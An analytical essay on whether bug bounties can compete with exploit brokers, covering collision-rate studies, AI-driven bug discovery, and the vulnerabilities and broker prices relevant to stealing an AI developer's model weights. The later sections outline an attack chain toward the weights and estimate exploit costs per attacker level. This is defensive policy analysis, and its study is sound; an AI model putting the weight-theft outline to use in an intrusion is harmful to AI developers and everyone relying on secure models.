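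Google's result fits the view that a company can get better bugs without paying broker prices. After the increase, its average top-tier payment was about 1 per cent of Crowdfense's $1.5 million offer for a Chrome chain, yet Google received many more top-tier bugs. But the program mostly buys bugs in Google's own web services, and brokers publish no prices for bugs in a single company's web services. Many of the researchers probably had no other buyer, so Google only had to persuade them to spend time on its program. The study is therefore good evidence about whether higher rewards attract more effort, but it provides very little evidence about whether a bounty can win an exploit that a broker also wants.

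The way a company pays can matter as much as the amount. Before 2013, according to Moussouris, researchers who found bugs in test versions of Internet Explorer held them until the final release, because Microsoft gave public credit only for bugs in finished products. Microsoft then offered a bounty at the start of the test period and got the reports much earlier. She told Computer Weekly (*Bug bounties not a silver bullet, Katie Moussouris warns*) that the bounty didn't increase the number of reports, which were "just more focussed". The veterans in Google's program responded similarly.

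### Bidding wars

Moussouris also argues that bounty programs would be outbid if they tried to match attackers' prices. *Statement of Katie Moussouris* (2018), her testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, says the defensive market "cannot compete directly with the offense market on price". Offensive buyers can always pay more, and in slides from a 2019 talk, *Security Should Be Smarter Not Harder*, she predicted that they would raise their prices in response to very large bounties. Because the number of people with the necessary skills is limited, both sides would end up paying more for about the same work.

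The maker is also at a disadvantage because it has to pay for every bug that qualifies, while an attacker may need only one. Google paid about $333,000 for the 20 top-tier bugs it received in the second half of 2024. At $1 million each, it would have paid $20 million, and an attacker could still have outbid it for one of them by paying slightly more than $1 million.

Google's increase doesn't really test this argument, because its rewards stayed far below broker prices and Wang and colleagues had no data on how brokers reacted. Two of their findings suggest that skill is scarce. The higher rewards attracted only a few people, who were very productive, and the supply of top-tier bugs fell within about a year. A company can be outbid for the most valuable exploits and still gain a lot from a moderate increase, since most bugs never attract a rival bid.

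### Staff who leave to hunt for bugs

Moussouris objects to very high rewards for a different reason, arguing that they would hurt the companies offering them. When Microsoft announced a $250,000 reward, she wrote that employees who maintain code for a yearly salary of about one bounty "are 1 bad meeting away from rage quitting to hunt bugs full time". Some companies let former employees collect bounties six months after leaving. She told Computer Weekly that hiring managers feared this would empty their security teams, and that people who can find design flaws in a chip should be working at the chip company to prevent them.

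In 2018 there was little sign that bounties paid well enough to draw highly skilled people away from jobs. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) used data from *Fixing a Hole*, a study Moussouris co-wrote, to calculate that the top 1 per cent of hunters found 1.17 bugs a month and earned an average of $16,544 a year. According to Moussouris's slides, about 100 of the more than 300,000 hackers registered on one leading platform had earned $100,000 or more in total. Alex Ionescu, a security architect, told CyberScoop that bounties would have to reach $500,000 to $1 million before highly skilled American programmers were likely to reconsider employment. Hunters have to pay for their own health insurance, and they can spend months on a bug and get nothing because someone else reported it first.

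Apple's maximum is now $2 million, well above Ionescu's threshold, but its largest known awards are at the bottom of his range. Google's rewards after July 2024 don't reach it either. The $333,000 for top-tier bugs was the total paid to everyone who found one in those six months, about what a large technology company can spend on one senior engineer in a year. The study has no employment records, so a few of the productive newcomers may have quit their jobs, but it would be surprising if many people had done so for these payments.

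Ionescu thought the damage was more likely in countries with lower wages, where one bounty of $5,000 or $10,000 might equal a developer's annual salary. Many small rewards could draw people there away from writing software, and lowering the advertised maximum reward would not prevent that.

The most troubling possibility is fraud. Nextgov's *Lawmakers probe bug bounty payouts* (2018) reports Moussouris's warning that very high bounties could lead a developer to write a bug into the code and have an outside partner report it. She had told The Register (2015) that six-figure rewards were particularly risky for less mature software, presumably because bugs in it are easier to find and a planted one would attract less suspicion. Google's data offer no direct evidence of whether this happens, because an accomplice's report would count as a valuable bug from a productive newcomer. An average payment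 of $16,626, split between two people, gives a developer little reason to risk a career at Google, but $1 million would be much more tempting.

Moussouris proposes paying instead for tools and techniques that help people find many bugs. She worked with researchers from MIT and Harvard on a model of the zero-day market, which HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* summarises. In the model, bounties still help to find bugs faster, especially in less mature software, but rewarding discovery tools is a more efficient way to shrink attackers' stockpiles of bugs. The recommendation dates from 2015, before AI made such tools much better and flooded bounty programs with their output.

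### Sellers a higher reward can't reach

All of this assumes a researcher who is free to choose her buyer. Many of the people who find the most valuable bugs aren't.

In Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software*, Moussouris says that very few researchers can find elite-level vulnerabilities, and that very few of those think bounties are worth pursuing. "They would rather have a nice contract or a full-time role," she says. If that role is at a company that sells exploits, the company owns what they find. An employee who reported one of its bugs to the software's maker would be giving away the employer's secrets, and Peter Williams went to prison for selling such secrets to a broker. A higher bounty might persuade an exploit developer to leave and work independently, or a student never to take the job, but it can't lawfully buy the bugs the company already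 has.

Staff at intelligence agencies and military hacking units spend thousands of hours looking for unknown flaws, according to The Record. An analyst who finds one has no right to sell it, and a larger reward would hardly affect a government's decision about whether to disclose it.

Researchers in China, by contrast, can often report a bug but can't keep it from the state. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) describes rules that took effect in September 2021 and require companies doing business in China to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about vulnerabilities in their products, or in products they use, within 48 hours of discovery. The ministry shares the reports with the police and with China's national computer emergency centre, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. Chambers'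 *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, lists the 48-hour deadline as still in force.

RAND described the law as requiring researchers to tell the state before the maker, but in other accounts it is somewhat less strict. According to Binary Defense, a security company, the rules forbid sharing a vulnerability with any foreigner except the maker of the affected product. The Atlantic Council says Chinese product providers have to notify the ministry within a few days of reporting a bug to its maker. A foreign bounty can therefore still receive bugs from China, and paying more may bring in more of them, but it can't keep them secret from the Chinese government.

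Some Chinese companies also supply bugs to the state directly. Cary and Del Rosso identified 151 security firms that have to provide vulnerabilities to a database run by the Ministry of State Security. The firms employ at least 1,190 vulnerability researchers and hand over at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, of which at least 141 are critical. By comparison, Google's main program received 957 bugs in two years. Many of the vulnerabilities the Chinese firms hand over, however, may be in Chinese software or of little use to an attacker.

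Even when a foreign maker gets a report from China, its fix is likely to come after the two-day deadline. Google tells researchers that an engineer may take a couple of weeks to look into a report, and the fix comes after that.

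## Whether bounty hunters and attackers find the same bugs

An attacker that never sells its bugs can still lose them if somebody else finds and reports them. The collision rate is the chance, usually per year, that another party will independently find a bug somebody is keeping secret. The higher the rate, the more a bounty reduces attackers' stocks of bugs. If the rate is low, hunters can report hundreds of bugs a year that include very few of the ones attackers hold.

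Attackers keep their bugs secret, so two studies from 2017 used substitute data to estimate how often others find the same bugs. One study's main estimate is two to four times the other's.

### A private stock of exploits

In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined 207 exploits that a private research group, which they called BUSBY, had collected between 2002 and 2016. They thought the group's stock was fairly similar to what a sophisticated state might hold.

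By the time of the study, outsiders had publicly disclosed the bugs behind 75 of the exploits. BUSBY had disclosed the bugs behind another eight, sometimes because it thought someone was about to find them. Another 66 exploits still worked against current software, and their bugs were still secret. Another 13 worked against products that their makers had stopped updating, and 21 no longer worked on current versions because programmers had rewritten the code. The status of the remaining 24 was uncertain.

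Ablon explains how she and her colleagues calculated the collision rate in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, her conference slides on the study. They imagined that the group reviewed its stock once a year and threw out every exploit whose bug had become public. The rate is the median of the yearly losses, 5.76 per cent, which they usually quote as 5.7. With a review every 90 days, the median loss was 0.87 per cent.

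At 5.7 per cent a year, a bug has a 94.3 per cent chance of staying secret through each year. The share that others find within five years is:

1 − 0.943⁵ ≈ 0.25, or 25 per cent

Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit lives for 6.9 years on average, which implies a much higher rate. If the risk is the same every year, as they assumed when calculating the average, about 13 per cent of exploits die each year and about half within five years.

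| Time since discovery | Share public at 5.7% a year | Share public with an average life of 6.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6% | 13% |
| 2 years | 11% | 25% |
| 5 years | 25% | 52% |
| 10 years | 44% | 77% |

Their survival curve fits the last column better. On that curve, a quarter of the exploits are dead after about a year and a half, half after 5.07 years, and three-quarters after 9.53 years.

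The two results probably differ mainly because of what Ablon and Bogart counted. They based the average life on 127 exploits that had a known discovery date and were clearly either secret or public. For the collision rate, they also counted exploits of unknown status and those whose bugs had disappeared when the code was rewritten, which raises the total but not the number that became public. Using a median also reduces the effect of years when many bugs became public, and the share that became public varied a lot from year to year, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points.

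For software that its maker still updates, 25 per cent in five years is therefore probably too low. Crowdfense claims that 93 per cent of its exploits were still unknown to the makers after ten months. That means the makers learned of about 8 per cent a year, which is between the two estimates.

The sample is small and comes from one group, which withheld an estimated 20 to 30 of its more recent exploits because they were too sensitive. Ablon and Bogart found no type of bug that reliably lived longer or shorter than the others. Makers were no quicker to fix severe bugs than minor ones, according to The Intercept (2017).

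Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* objects that the study measured how often secret bugs become public, while critics of government stockpiles worry more about rival spy agencies finding them in secret. Public discovery is still the more useful measure for judging a bounty, because it usually leads to a fix. But the people who made these bugs public included makers' own engineers and security companies as well as bounty hunters, so bounties can account for only part of the 5.7 per cent.

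Collisions do more damage to an attacker that depends on a chain of exploits. Suppose a chain uses four exploits like BUSBY's and fails if any one becomes public. At 5.7 per cent a year for each exploit, the chance of losing the chain within a year is 1 − 0.943⁴, or 21 per cent. At the higher rate it is 44 per cent. These figures assume that the four discoveries are independent. An attacker with spare exploits can also replace the one it lost.

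A later RAND report estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working would cost between $125 million and $375 million over five years, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how long the bugs will last.

### Bugs that two people reported

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public and company records instead of a secret stockpile of bugs. It counted how many of 2,679 bugs, nearly all of high or critical severity, had reports from at least two independent finders.

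| Product | Period | Bugs | Found more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures correct a first version that relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug database. Google's automated testing system had generated many of those duplicates, and others were repeat reports from one person. Herr and Schneier admitted the error in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017) and withdrew a claim about how many of the US National Security Agency's bugs other people would find. The corrections lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

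The corrected count still includes bugs found by both an outsider and Google's own fuzzers, which are programs that feed junk data to software until it crashes. Herr and colleagues defend including these bugs because attackers can run fuzzers too. That is reasonable, but it means that part of the 10.8 per cent is overlap between bounty hunters and Google's fuzzers.

The records also miss many collisions. People have little reason to report a bug that is already public, so the count effectively stops when the fix comes out. It also leaves out anyone who found the bug and kept quiet, as an attacker would. Even well-known collisions can be missing. Two teams found the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

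Severe bugs may be rediscovered less often than minor ones. Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that 16.9 per cent of its most severe bugs had been found more than once, compared with 28.1 and 25.8 per cent in the next two severity classes. If this pattern holds generally, an average over all reports overstates how often hunters will find the bugs that a strong attacker wants.

### Why the estimates disagree

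Herr and colleagues' data includes only bugs that somebody found and was willing to report, so easy bugs are probably overrepresented. Skilled people had turned BUSBY's bugs into exploits. About 60 per cent of those bugs were in closed-source products, mostly Microsoft's, while all four products that Herr and colleagues studied are open source.

The studies also start counting at different points. Herr and colleagues count from when someone reports a bug, often while other people are examining the same code. More than 60 per cent of the repeat discoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Ablon and Bogart count from when a private group finds a bug, in code that nobody else may be examining.

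The gap is widest over short periods. Within three months of the first report, somebody else had reported 9.5 per cent of the Chrome bugs and 20.2 per cent of the Android bugs, compared with 0.87 per cent of BUSBY's stock in 90 days. Over a year, the gap is much smaller if BUSBY's annual rate is really about 13 per cent.

BUSBY's stockpile is the better guide to a state attacker's bugs, because the group chose its bugs for use. It suggests that bounties shrink a stockpile over years but provide little protection against an operation that needs a bug for only a few weeks.

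Most earlier estimates of the collision rate were below 10 per cent. According to Herr and colleagues, Microsoft credited more than one finder for just under 8 per cent of the bugs in its bulletins from 2002 to 2004, and a 2013 study put the rate for Chrome at 4.6 per cent. A simulation by Moussouris and others gave 9 per cent for immature software and less than 1 per cent for hardened software. A simulation is weak evidence, but it makes sense that collisions become rarer once people have found the easy bugs.

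A more recent study, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), estimates how hard bugs are to find in Chromium (the open-source code behind Chrome) and Firefox from the chance that the same bug is found more than once. It concludes that finding and patching bugs makes it harder for attackers to find them. It also argues that a report is worth more if an attacker would probably have found the bug before the company's own experts did. By that standard, a company gains very little from paying for even a severe bug if its staff would soon have found it themselves.

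### Estimating coverage from two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch roughly equals the share of all the fish that they caught the first time. Researchers can apply this method, called capture-recapture, to bugs by treating the hunters' reports as the first catch and the bugs attackers find as the second.

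Suppose that hunters report 40 bugs in a product, attackers are caught using 10, and 2 bugs are in both sets. The hunters found 2 of the 10 known attacker bugs, so their coverage of that set is 20 per cent. If they were equally likely to find any bug in the product, their 40 reports are also 20 per cent of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 10 ÷ 2 = 200

Hunters and attackers together have found 48 different bugs, which leaves an estimated 152 that neither group has found.

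With numbers this small, one bug makes a big difference. The estimated total would be 400 if only one bug were in both sets, and 133 if three were. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 20 per cent coverage runs from about 3 to 56 per cent. If the attackers used the two shared bugs before the maker fixed them, attacker coverage is zero.

The method fails when the two groups search different products. Imagine a company whose website and remote-access gateway each contain 100 bugs. Hunters find 36 in the website and 4 in the gateway, while attackers use 1 website bug and 9 gateway bugs. The expected overlap is:

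(1 × 0.36) + (9 × 0.04) = 0.72 bugs

The method would then estimate about 556 bugs, when there are only 200. The hunters have still found 20 per cent of all the bugs, but they can be expected to have found only about 7 per cent of the attackers' bugs. If both groups prefer easy bugs, the overlap is large and the estimated total is too low.

Estimates of coverage will be too high if only careless attackers get caught. These attackers probably rely more on easy bugs, which hunters are also most likely to find. Suppose that more careful attackers used another 30 bugs without anyone noticing, and hunters reported none of them. True coverage would then be 2 out of 40, or 5 per cent.

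A list of bugs that attackers were caught using undercounts the cases in which a bounty worked. If a hunter reports a bug and the maker fixes it in time, an attacker may give up on it, and then nobody will catch the attacker using it.

### The 90 zero-days exploited in 2025

Pesoli and colleagues report that Google's threat intelligence group counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, 48 per cent of them (about 43) in enterprise products. The count includes only detected attacks, so the true number must be higher.

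None of the 90 bugs would count toward attacker coverage even if a bounty later paid for all of them, because attackers used each one before the maker fixed it. The count doesn't measure how many other bugs attackers would have used if hunters hadn't reported them first, so it can't be turned into a percentage.

It would still help to know how each bug was found. The total of 90 combines bugs that hunters found independently while attackers were using them with bugs that investigators recovered from hacked machines. Only the first kind is a collision, which suggests that hunters are looking in the right places. The second kind doesn't count as one, even if the investigator claimed a reward.

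The large share of enterprise products is a problem for bounties, since most hunters work on websites, which they can test from home. One research company told Ablon and Bogart that its consultants found more zero-days than its research arm did. They suggested that a researcher can easily spend a month setting up the software and database that a consultant finds already running at a client's office. A bounty hunter, who may earn nothing, has even less reason to do that setup.

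### Bugs found by AI

Mozilla reported 271 bugs that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, had identified for version 150 of its Firefox browser. It rated 180 of them high severity. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of them high severity. Pesoli and colleagues stress that Mozilla's results came from a whole system, built on its existing fuzzing infrastructure to generate tests, run them in parallel and remove duplicates.

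Herr and colleagues' Firefox sample had 472 high-severity and critical bugs from five years, or about 94 a year. The counting rules differ, but the 180 severe bugs are nearly two years' worth at that rate.

How much this hurts an attacker depends on how many serious bugs Firefox contains. Suppose an attacker secretly holds five serious bugs, and the 180 are a random sample of all the serious ones. If Firefox had 300 serious bugs, the attacker would lose three of its five on average. If there were 1,000, it would lose about one. Nobody knows the number, but Ablon's slides suggest that long bug lifetimes and low collision rates may be a sign that bugs are plentiful.

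The bugs that AI finds probably aren't a random sample, which could be bad for people who stockpile bugs. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview also found long-lived bugs in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool. An attacker who knew of such bugs could have expected them to stay undiscovered, because they had survived years of ordinary testing.

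In one public case, AI apparently found a bug that an attacker was about to use. Big Sleep, a bug-finding AI agent developed by Google's Project Zero and DeepMind teams, found a memory flaw in SQLite, a database built into a huge number of programs. According to Ellis, Google's threat intelligence group separately judged that someone was preparing to exploit the flaw. He calls this the first publicly documented case of an AI agent stopping an exploit before it was used. The case is good evidence that attackers and defenders sometimes find the same bugs, but one success among the more than 20 bugs credited to Big Sleep can't establish how often. It is weaker evidence of independent discovery if the intelligence group's information helped direct the search.

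Bounty hunters found neither the Firefox bugs nor the SQLite flaw. When the maker runs the search itself, it can take bugs away from attackers even if the bounty's coverage doesn't rise. Hunters who later use the same tools will mostly find bugs the maker has already fixed.

### Do shared tools lead to the same bugs?

If attackers and defenders use the same models, they may well find the same bugs. Before language models could find bugs, Ablon and Bogart noted that even deeply buried ones could have a high collision rate if several researchers used the same techniques. The collision rate for BUSBY's stock would then be too low for today, because it comes from a time when people did most of the searching with their own methods.

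Researchers also change sides and take their techniques with them. Many researchers at Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, previously worked for governments or companies that sell exploits, according to Ablon and Bogart. They are probably more likely than ordinary bounty hunters to find the bugs that a state holds. Ablon and Bogart estimated that there are between 300 and 3,000 top researchers worldwide, and reported that each skill level tends to find fairly distinct types of bugs.

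Ellis expects the distinction to last, arguing that AI helps experts most on well-defended products. He cites the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, in which seven automated systems searched 54 million lines of code. Together they found 54 of 63 planted bugs and 18 real ones that nobody knew about. Elite security teams built the top three systems.

The contest only weakly supports his view. People had to build every entry, so it couldn't show what a model would do without experts. The totals also don't show how many bugs were found by more than one system, which is what matters for collisions. The contest also took place before Mythos Preview's results on Firefox. Ellis himself cites a September 2025 preprint in which AI made some progress towards breaking into Android phones on its own.

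Both views could be right about different bugs. Suppose that shared tools can find 70 per cent of the bugs an attacker uses, and that hunters report 90 per cent of those but only 5 per cent of the rest. If the maker fixes them all in time, coverage is:

(0.70 × 0.90) + (0.30 × 0.05) ≈ 0.65, or 65 per cent

The attacker can respond by running the same tools and avoiding the bugs they find, since somebody will probably report those soon. If this cuts the share of the attacker's bugs that tools can find from 70 to 20 per cent, coverage falls to 22 per cent, even though the hunters are doing as well as before. BUSBY's decision to disclose some bugs that it expected to lose anyway shows that people who hold exploits think about collisions.

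The attacker still has to give up its easiest bugs and find harder ones. That may be enough to stop a criminal group. An agency with expert staff, or with a better model than the defenders have, is more likely to keep finding bugs that nobody reports.

### The delay before a fix

A collision helps only once the fix reaches the machines the attacker wants to break into. If hunters report half of an attacker's bugs, and the fix arrives in time for 60 per cent of those, coverage is 30 per cent of the attacker's bugs.

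So far, AI has sped up finding bugs more than fixing them. Ellis cites Project Zero data showing a median of about 15 days between an attack becoming public and the patch. He says a vendor that finds a bug five days sooner may still need six weeks to get the fix to users. RAND found that minor updates come out every 20 days on average for mobile phones, but only every 178 days for industrial control systems.

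The longer this delay lasts, the more likely it is that someone else, possibly an attacker, will find the bug too. In Herr and colleagues' Android data, the share of bugs with a second finder rose from 13.9 per cent one month after the first report to 20.2 per cent after three months.

AI may lengthen the wait by giving developers more bugs to fix than they can handle. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources. Pesoli and colleagues expect checking reports, writing fixes and releasing them to become the main constraint, especially for open-source projects with few maintainers.

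A state that sees reports early can use the delay too. China's national vulnerability database usually publishes quickly, and it publishes before its American counterpart 43 per cent of the time. When Chinese state hackers are exploiting the bug, that falls to 3 per cent, according to research that Ellis cites. This suggests that officials hold back some entries while the hackers use the bugs. A large overlap between the bugs that bounty hunters and attackers find may therefore mean only that the attackers saw the hunters' reports.

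Releasing a fix can also lead to more attacks, because it shows other attackers where the bug was. In 2021 one Chinese group exploited a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, two days before anyone reported it to Microsoft. Within 24 hours of the public patch, several other Chinese groups were exploiting it on a large scale against servers that hadn't yet been updated.

Even a prompt fix can leave copies of a bug in other products. Ablon and Bogart describe a flaw that let attackers escape the sandbox in a Microsoft product. Microsoft patched it, but programmers had already copied the flawed code into another company's product, where the bug remained secret and usable.

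## Which bugs a thief of model weights would need, and who pays for them

RAND's Sella Nevo outlined to Rodriguez and Harris one way an outside attacker could steal an AI developer's weights. The attacker gets an employee to open a message or a website, runs code on the employee's computer, moves on to the company's servers and copies the weights out. Each step may require a different bug, and most of the products involved are made by companies other than the AI developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public theft of model weights as of December 2025, so this outline can't be checked against a real case.

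### Attacks that depend on unknown bugs

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, each a way of getting closer to the weights. Many, such as guessing passwords, bribing staff or breaking in with guns, don't involve bugs. Six depend mainly on bugs that the product's maker doesn't know about. A few others, such as defeating a device's physical protection, may also involve such bugs.

An attacker can find and exploit individual zero-days, or get access to zero-days in bulk. They can also exploit mistakes in the code of the access control system, which controls who can open what, or weaknesses in its encryption and identity checks. The other two methods are specific to AI. The attacker can exploit bugs in the software and hardware used for machine learning, or use prompts that cause a machine running the model to execute their code.

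RAND asked experts to rate how feasible each vector was for each level of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A rating is a rough estimate of the chance that a single operation succeeds. It reflects whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it and whether the attacker would think it worth the cost and risk. The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with basic protection, so the ratings probably overstate the danger to a developer with better security. But attackers can try more than once. If ten independent operations each have a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent.

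Nevo expects attackers to start having individual zero-days at OC3, the level of criminal syndicates. RAND associates bulk access to zero-days with capable states, and the experts disagreed about this vector more than about most others. They disagreed much less about digital attacks in general, including those on access control systems. They mainly agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific vectors was very uncertain.

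Eight of the 38 vectors had ratings of 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher ratings for OC4 or OC5. A developer can leave those eight until later if it only wants to keep out criminals, but not if it worries about states. The experts were less sure about states. Some told RAND that standard industry practice would stop even the most capable states, while others said that nothing physically possible would. Nevo thinks the evidence rules out the first view. He thinks the second is slightly too pessimistic, because states have sometimes failed to get information they wanted.

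RAND also separates bugs in software that nearly everyone uses from bugs in software that matters for a particular target. Large organisations invest heavily in finding bugs in widely used software because it offers more victims, and they use those bugs in many operations. An attacker interested in only one company can instead study the less common products it uses, where Nevo thinks the attacker has a better chance of finding a bug. Broker price lists mostly cover popular products. A bug in a niche product could be what a thief needs, even if no broker lists a price for it and no bounty covers it.

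### The products between an attacker and the weights

Phones, browsers and laptops handle messages and web pages from strangers, so an attack can easily start there. Edge devices, such as remote-access gateways, are also exposed to the internet. According to TrendAI, about 33,000 installations of one such gateway, Ivanti Connect Secure, are in use, mostly at companies and governments. Each connects directly to its organisation's directory of user accounts, so an attacker who breaks into one is well placed to steal passwords.

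An identity system checks who is logging in and sends other systems that person's permissions. An attacker who controls it may be able to pose as any employee. Further inside the network, the attacker may have to escape from a virtual machine or a container, which separates programs that share an operating system.

Accelerators are the chips that run AI models. They need drivers, which let the operating system use them, and firmware, which is software stored on the device. The developer also runs its own services, such as a chat website, an interface for business customers and internal tools.

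The table matches each class of product with the company that would have to fix a bug in it. The broker prices are advertised maximums from Crowdfense's list. A dash means the figure is missing, not that the reward is zero.

| Class of product | Who would fix the bug | Owner's top reward | Top broker price | Would Anthropic's bounty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click | Apple | $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses | $7 million | No |
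| iPhone, through a web page | Apple | $1 million | $3.5 million | No |
| Android phone, zero-click | Google and phone makers | $1.5 million (Pixel) | $5 million | No |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | Google | $250,000 | $1.5 million | No |
| Windows laptop, zero-click | Microsoft | – | $1 million | No |
| Edge and remote-access devices | Cisco, Fortinet, Ivanti and others | – | $100,000 | Probably only for Anthropic's own setup errors |
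| Identity systems | Microsoft, Okta and others | – | None listed | Probably only for Anthropic's own setup errors |
| Virtual machine software | VMware, Microsoft and cloud companies | – | $500,000 | Probably only for Anthropic's own setup errors |
| Container software | Open-source projects and cloud companies | – | None listed | Probably only for Anthropic's own setup errors |
| Accelerator drivers and firmware | Nvidia and other chip makers | – | None listed | No |
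| The developer's own services | The AI developer | $100,000 before bonuses (OpenAI); reportedly $10,000 (Anthropic) | None listed | Yes |

The ratio of the broker's maximum price to Apple's maximum bounty is the same for an iPhone attack that starts from a web page as for a zero-click attack. Phones and browsers are the only classes with good figures for both bounties and broker prices, and they are also the classes brokers want most.

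For virtual machines, the Pwn2Own contest substitutes for the missing rewards. TrendAI's Zero Day Initiative runs the contest, in which researchers attack fully updated products for prizes. In Vancouver in 2024, the prize for escaping a VMware virtual machine was between $150,000 and $250,000. Crowdfense offers $500,000 for a virtual machine escape, only twice the top prize, whereas its maximum for a complete attack on a phone is 28 times the largest prize at the 2023 Toronto contest.

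A researcher might reasonably prefer the contest. Under the earlier example's assumptions, a bounty of about $105,000 would be worth as much to her as selling an escape to a broker, and even the smallest VMware prize is larger. But she can win a prize only at a scheduled event, and may lose it if someone else demonstrates the same bug first. A developer that rents its servers depends on the cloud company's virtualisation software, which may not be the product in the contest.

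Pwn2Own is less useful for edge devices because, according to TrendAI, it excludes corporate firewalls and routers like those from Cisco and Fortinet. The nearest comparison is with Sophos, which also sells firewalls. Crowdfense offers $100,000 for an exploit against Sophos's network equipment, while Sophos itself pays at most $80,000 for a bug in its Windows security software and may pay less for one in its firewalls.

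Accelerators are the most worrying gap. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the firmware in these chips is usually not audited and that machine learning infrastructure is "shockingly insecure" compared with other software. Developers rush products to market, and tools for training models depend on a lot of third-party code. Some of these tools carry warnings in their documentation against using them where security matters.

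TrendAI's survey includes no price for an accelerator exploit. Demand may be low, because brokers' customers mostly spy on people, and a target's phone is more useful to them than a chip in a data centre. If bugs in this software are as common as Nevo suggests, a thief may also be able to find one without paying a broker. Neither explanation would mean the software is safe. Nevo was speaking in 2024, and chip makers may have improved their checks since.

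The developer's own reward therefore clearly applies to only one of the eleven rows. Suppose an attacker would use ten bugs, two of them in the developer's own services. If the developer's bounty catches both in time, its attacker coverage is 20 per cent, and paying more can't raise it. If the owners of the other products catch two of the other eight, the attacker loses four bugs in total, two of them because of companies that may never have considered model weights.

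Google is in a better position because it also makes Chrome, Android and much of its own cloud software, so its bounties for those products give its weights some protection. An AI developer without such products can't raise Apple's or Fortinet's rewards, but it can consider them when choosing what to buy. RAND recommends reviewing suppliers' security from level 2 upwards. Other things being equal, a supplier that pays well for serious bugs and fixes them quickly is probably a better choice than one that does neither.

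### What Anthropic's rules leave out

Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 limit the program to the company's own infrastructure and code. If a report leads Anthropic to coordinate a fix by another company, Anthropic may pay the researcher $100. Apple pays up to $2 million for an iPhone exploit chain. Anthropic can't fix iPhones and has no reason to compete with Apple for such a report, so its small payment doesn't show that it considers the chain harmless.

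The rules also exclude four kinds of attack that a weight thief might well use: physical intrusion, compromises involving an insider, social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker) and dependency hijacking (getting a company's software to include a harmful package in place of the genuine one).

RAND lists seven attack vectors that use physical access and five that use people, such as bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate. These 12 and social engineering, which RAND counts separately, are wholly or mostly outside Anthropic's bounty. They make up about a third of RAND's 38 vectors, but not necessarily a third of the danger, because some, such as a military takeover, are very unlikely in most countries.

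Dependency hijacking may be the most important exclusion for ordinary attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered attacks through the software supply chain feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. They were rating the theft of research ideas, which can leak in a short document, whereas a large model's weights take up terabytes. But the same malicious package could give an attacker a foothold for either kind of theft.

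The exclusions are sensible, because a company would be reckless to invite thousands of strangers to deceive its staff, offer them bribes or climb its fences. It can more safely hire a few people under contract to test these defences. RAND recommends this from level 3, where the measures include testing physical security and hiring an elite outside team that can see the system's design and code. The team also simulates insiders and gives particular attention to the weights. Anthropic may do all of this privately, so its defences as a whole can't be judged from its bounty rules.

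Anthropic also excludes widely publicised zero-days that have no patch, or whose patch is less than 30 days old. Under another clause of the same rules, it decides case by case when the patch is less than seven days old, so a bug with a five-day-old patch seems to fall under both. Either way, Anthropic avoids paying for news that its security team has presumably seen. But during the weeks when attackers are most likely to be looking for an exposed machine, researchers have little financial reason to check whether Anthropic has missed one.

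Anthropic's rules also list account takeovers as out of scope. This may only mean that researchers must not break into other people's accounts while testing, which another rule already forbids. If the exclusion also covers the underlying bugs, Anthropic is much stricter than OpenAI, which gives a ChatGPT account takeover as an example of a bug that could earn about $51,577.

Even when a bug qualifies for a bounty, Anthropic forbids the researcher to exploit it further than she needs to prove it, or to download or keep any data. She may combine bugs in one report when she needs several to demonstrate the harm. But if she gets control of one server, she normally can't explore the network to see whether the weights are within reach. Without these limits, a thief could copy the weights and claim to be doing research. The limits also mean that a bounty mostly tests the first steps of a theft,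 rather than later ones such as finding the weights and copying them.

### What it would cost to buy the exploits

Crowdfense's prices allow a rough estimate of what an attacker would pay for several classes of exploit, assuming he needs a way in, an exploit that gives him administrator privileges on Linux ($100,000) and an escape from a virtual machine ($500,000). The table compares the total cost for each of three ways in with RAND's budgets.

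| Way in | Total price | Share of OC3's $1 million | Share of OC4's $10 million | Share of OC5's $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge device, $100,000 | $700,000 | 70% | 7% | 0.07% |
| Chrome on a desktop, $1.5 million | $2.1 million | 210% | 21% | 0.21% |
| iPhone, zero-click, $7 million | $7.6 million | 760% | 76% | 0.76% |

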